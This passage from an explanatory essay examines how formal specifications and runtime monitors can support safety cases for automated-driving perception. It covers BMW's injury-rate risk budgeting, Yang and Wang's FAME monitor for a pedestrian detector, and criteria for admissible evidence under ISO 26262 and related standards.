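Werling and colleagues object that existing standards don't explain how to derive the numbers for such requirements. They write that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's risk target into component targets but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done this. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

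In their own method, the target is that the system causes injuries less often than human drivers. For a sudden event, they calculate

rate of injuries = rate of the event × P(dangerous reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose engineers allow one severe injury per billion hours from pedestrians stepping into the lane. If a pedestrian does so once in 10,000 hours, half of the dangerous reactions lead to a collision and a fifth of the collisions cause a severe injury, the probability of a dangerous reaction can be at most

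10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁴

This limit still applies to the vehicle, and showing that the vehicle meets it would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. To relate the limit to the detector, engineers need a model of how detection errors, tracking and braking combine. Werling and colleagues built such a model from measured errors and simulated it, whereas the freight-train assessment calculated its system rate from an assumed miss rate.

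Werling and colleagues criticize ISO 26262 for expecting engineers to resolve every error they find, which is unrealistic for perception. In their framework, a component may sometimes violate a requirement as long as the risk model includes those violations and the total risk stays below the target. A formula can therefore provide useful evidence even if the module doesn't always satisfy it, because a monitor can measure how often the module violates it.

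### A formal monitor as a safety mechanism

Engineers can install a monitor that reacts when a detector violates its specification, instead of proving that the detector meets it. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose FAME, a framework that compiles signal temporal logic formulas into online monitors. These monitors can trigger a response such as a controlled stop.

The monitor was tested on a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. It checked a rule that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

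| | Ordinary runs | Difficult runs (rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Failures counted | not stated as a number of runs | 31 |
| Failures the monitor detected | – | 29 |
| False alarms | 0 | not reported |

The 94% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%. The rate could be lower for other kinds of failure, because the difficult conditions tend to make a detector lose confidence or drop an object for a few frames, which is what the rule checks for.

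In both failures the monitor missed, the network had labeled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians, so it never applied. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must not be labeled a statue. That would help only in testing, where ground truth is available.

Yang and Wang argue that ISO 26262 would allow engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between the network and the monitor, so that the monitor only has to meet a lower level such as B. However, if engineers rely on two software components being independent, the standard requires them to analyze failures that could affect both. FAME's monitor gets its list of objects from the network, so it will also miss a pedestrian the network never reports, unless it also uses a second sensor.

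### Should an assessor accept the result?

The argument for accepting a formal result has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The formula captures the safety requirement.
2. The check is sound, so if the program reports that the formula holds on a trace, it does.
3. The traces represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.
4. The result therefore supports the claim that the module is safe enough.

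A formula can fail to capture the requirement by allowing dangerous behavior, as FAME's rule did when the network misclassified a pedestrian as a statue. An English requirement may have the same gap, but with a formula, a program can search for runs in which the formula holds and the vehicle is still in danger. Yang and Wang make this part of their design process. They simulate sensor faults and bad weather, and revise the formula when it misses a hazard or raises a false alarm. This finds only the gaps that the chosen tests reveal, and their final experiment still exposed another.

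The soundness of the check is easier to defend. Monitoring software can have bugs, but engineers can test it against a separate offline evaluation, as Yang and Wang did. ISO 26262 also has a procedure for qualifying software tools.

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* also offers a precedent from ordinary software. Engineers write requirements as contracts in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, and a tool proves that the code satisfies them. NVIDIA argues that this process meets the standard's requirements for designing and verifying software units. But these contracts describe a program's own variables. A requirement such as "pedestrian detected" also depends on who is on the road, so even a sound monitor relies on correct labels or sensors.

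A formula cannot establish whether the traces represent operation. Hawkins's detector is meant for British roads, but its images were taken in Germany with a different camera. He argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, and he removes signs not used in Britain. An assessor still has to judge whether any remaining differences matter.

A carmaker can make this premise easier to defend by limiting where and when the system operates. The traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' example does not activate in rain or at construction sites. Under their framework, a carmaker can also temporarily disable a system on stretches of road where monitoring reveals a problem.

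Even if all three premises are true, the result may be the wrong kind of evidence for a particular claim. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for evidence from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety arguments for machine learning. It then assesses whether a method's type of output could satisfy each one. One criterion for identifying hazards requires a chain of cause and effect from an input condition, such as glare, to dangerous behavior, so a ranked list of influential features cannot satisfy it, however accurate the ranking.

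Priyadershi and colleagues scored six methods of explaining a network's output but did not score formal specifications. By their criteria, a monitor's verdict would probably be admissible for monitoring during operation, where the criteria include whether a signal can be computed fast enough in the vehicle and whether it can reveal anomalies. The verdict would fail the cause-and-effect criterion, since "violated at 3.2 seconds" does not identify a cause.

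Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. In the team's experiment on recorded driving, a causal model produced the right type of output but detected only three of seven kinds of image disturbance at the main statistical threshold, while a simple before-and-after comparison detected all seven. The team, all NVIDIA employees, also scored the methods, so independent scoring would make the rubric more convincing.

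None of these publications is a complete safety case built on a formal perception specification. Hawkins works through one iteration for an example component, Yang and Wang tested their monitor only in simulation, and NVIDIA's process is for ordinary code. BMW's framework comes closest because it supported the approval of a real product, but Werling and colleagues simplified the numbers in their published examples, and they treat perception errors statistically. They suggest describing the vehicle's intended behavior with text and SysML diagrams, which ISO 26262 classifies as semi-formal.
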